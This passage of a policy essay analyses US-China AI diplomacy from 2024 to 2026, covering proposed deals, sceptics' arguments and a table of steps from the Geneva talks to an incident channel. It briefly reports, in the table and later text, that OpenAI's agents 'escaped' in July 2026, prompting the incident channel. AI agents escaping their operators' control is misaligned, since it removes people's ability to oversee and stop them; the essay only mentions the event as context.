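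In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any slowdown that would leave it permanently in second place. He argues that to get a mutual deal, Washington needs to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development if Beijing refuses. This fits the finding of Downs and colleagues that deeper agreements need stronger penalties. But the threat could also confirm Beijing's suspicion that Americans use safety as an excuse to contain China. A penalty that either side could impose for a breach both had defined beforehand would carry less of that risk.

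### Sceptics of any deal

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that a small agreement would be a step in the wrong direction. They expect China to sign rules and ignore them, while American courts force American companies to obey. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements. They also cite Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which helped countries build weapons. They recommend that the United States deny China chips and manufacturing tools and develop AI as fast as possible.

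Their argument is strongest against limits on training, where a country could gain a lot by cheating and inspectors might miss it. It is much weaker against incident alerts, because China would gain little by joining a channel and then staying silent about an accident that Americans might discover anyway. Their use of history is also selective, since the Soviet Union did destroy its intermediate-range missiles under inspection. Atoms for Peace is a better warning against sharing tests of dangerous capabilities than against setting up a hotline.

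American politicians are divided too, and not simply by party. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that he did not see a path to cooperation and feared that talks would lead to intellectual property theft. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach because he wanted some kind of international agreement. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote in June that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. That was still true six months later, since none of the autumn's understandings limited an AI model.

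### What drove the steps of 2024 to 2026

Listed in order, the two countries' agreements look like a staircase. Each step also followed some other event that could explain it.

| Step | Possible debt to earlier talks | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Unofficial dialogues had prepared the ground | Biden and Xi had eased tensions in November 2023 |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Officials had met in Geneva | A year of diplomacy; Biden was about to leave office |
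| Decision to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | Unofficial contacts had continued | Mythos had appeared; a trade truce was holding |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | The leaders had decided in May to talk | OpenAI's agents had escaped in July |
| Principle on military decisions, November 2026 | It extends the Lima statement | Armed forces were using more AI in war |

There is some evidence that narrow agreements lead to broader ones. MacCarthy and Schonander credit unofficial dialogues with helping to prepare the Geneva talks. Lonergan sees a similarity to the Lima statement in China's September 2026 account of the White House meeting, which says AI must stay under human control. The clearest sign is the principle that Bessent announced in November, as Reuters reported, because it extends human control from the use of nuclear weapons to other major military action. But Beijing has not confirmed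 the principle, and "human control" was already a familiar phrase in Chinese diplomacy.

The long gap in official AI talks before 2026 is harder to reconcile with steady growth from narrow agreements to broader ones. China raised AI as a field for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the leaders did not discuss it in depth and that no talks had followed by early May 2026. If the Lima statement had created momentum, it would most likely have shown at that meeting. The talks that began in 2026 also had new leaders on the American side, a different ministry in charge and a different main subject.

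The Lima statement on AI and nuclear weapons seems to have come more from a decision by the two leaders than from a habit of cooperation between their officials. In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and the talks were still suspended when Xi agreed to the statement four months later.

New capabilities better explain the timing in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April the turning point for restarting the talks, and Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. Just before the summit, Singer argued that the two sides could now hold a conversation that had been impossible in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had begun testing models for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. The agenda also followed events. Bessent spoke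 of keeping models away from non-state actors soon after Mythos had alarmed the banks, and American officials proposed an incident channel two months after the agents escaped.

Calmer relations also mattered, because a frightening model released in the middle of a tariff war might have produced only more export controls. An essay from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, dates the current calm to June 2025, when an agreement in London halted the tariff war and Chinese moves to withhold critical minerals. The two countries' leaders built on that agreement in South Korea that October and in Beijing in May 2026. Better relations gave them regular occasions to agree on something, and the new models made AI an urgent topic. In November 2023, Biden and Xi had likewise used one meeting to restore military contacts and agree to talks about AI.

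People who accept this account disagree about how to respond. CIRSD's essay recommends identifying subjects on which cooperation is too important to fail and protecting them from other disputes. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* argues that such "surgical collaboration" probably won't be enough, and calls for deep economic, cultural and scientific engagement so that each society can see more of what the other is doing. The record so far fits Nonzero's argument better, since official AI talks have advanced only when the wider relationship was improving.

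The earlier steps probably made the later ones easier by supplying tested wording and experts who already knew each other, but they do not seem to have caused the later steps. Stronger evidence that narrow agreements lead to broader ones would be a new commitment that resulted from running the incident channel rather than from alarm over another model. Another sign would be officials continuing to answer the channel during a dispute over Taiwan, as American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.
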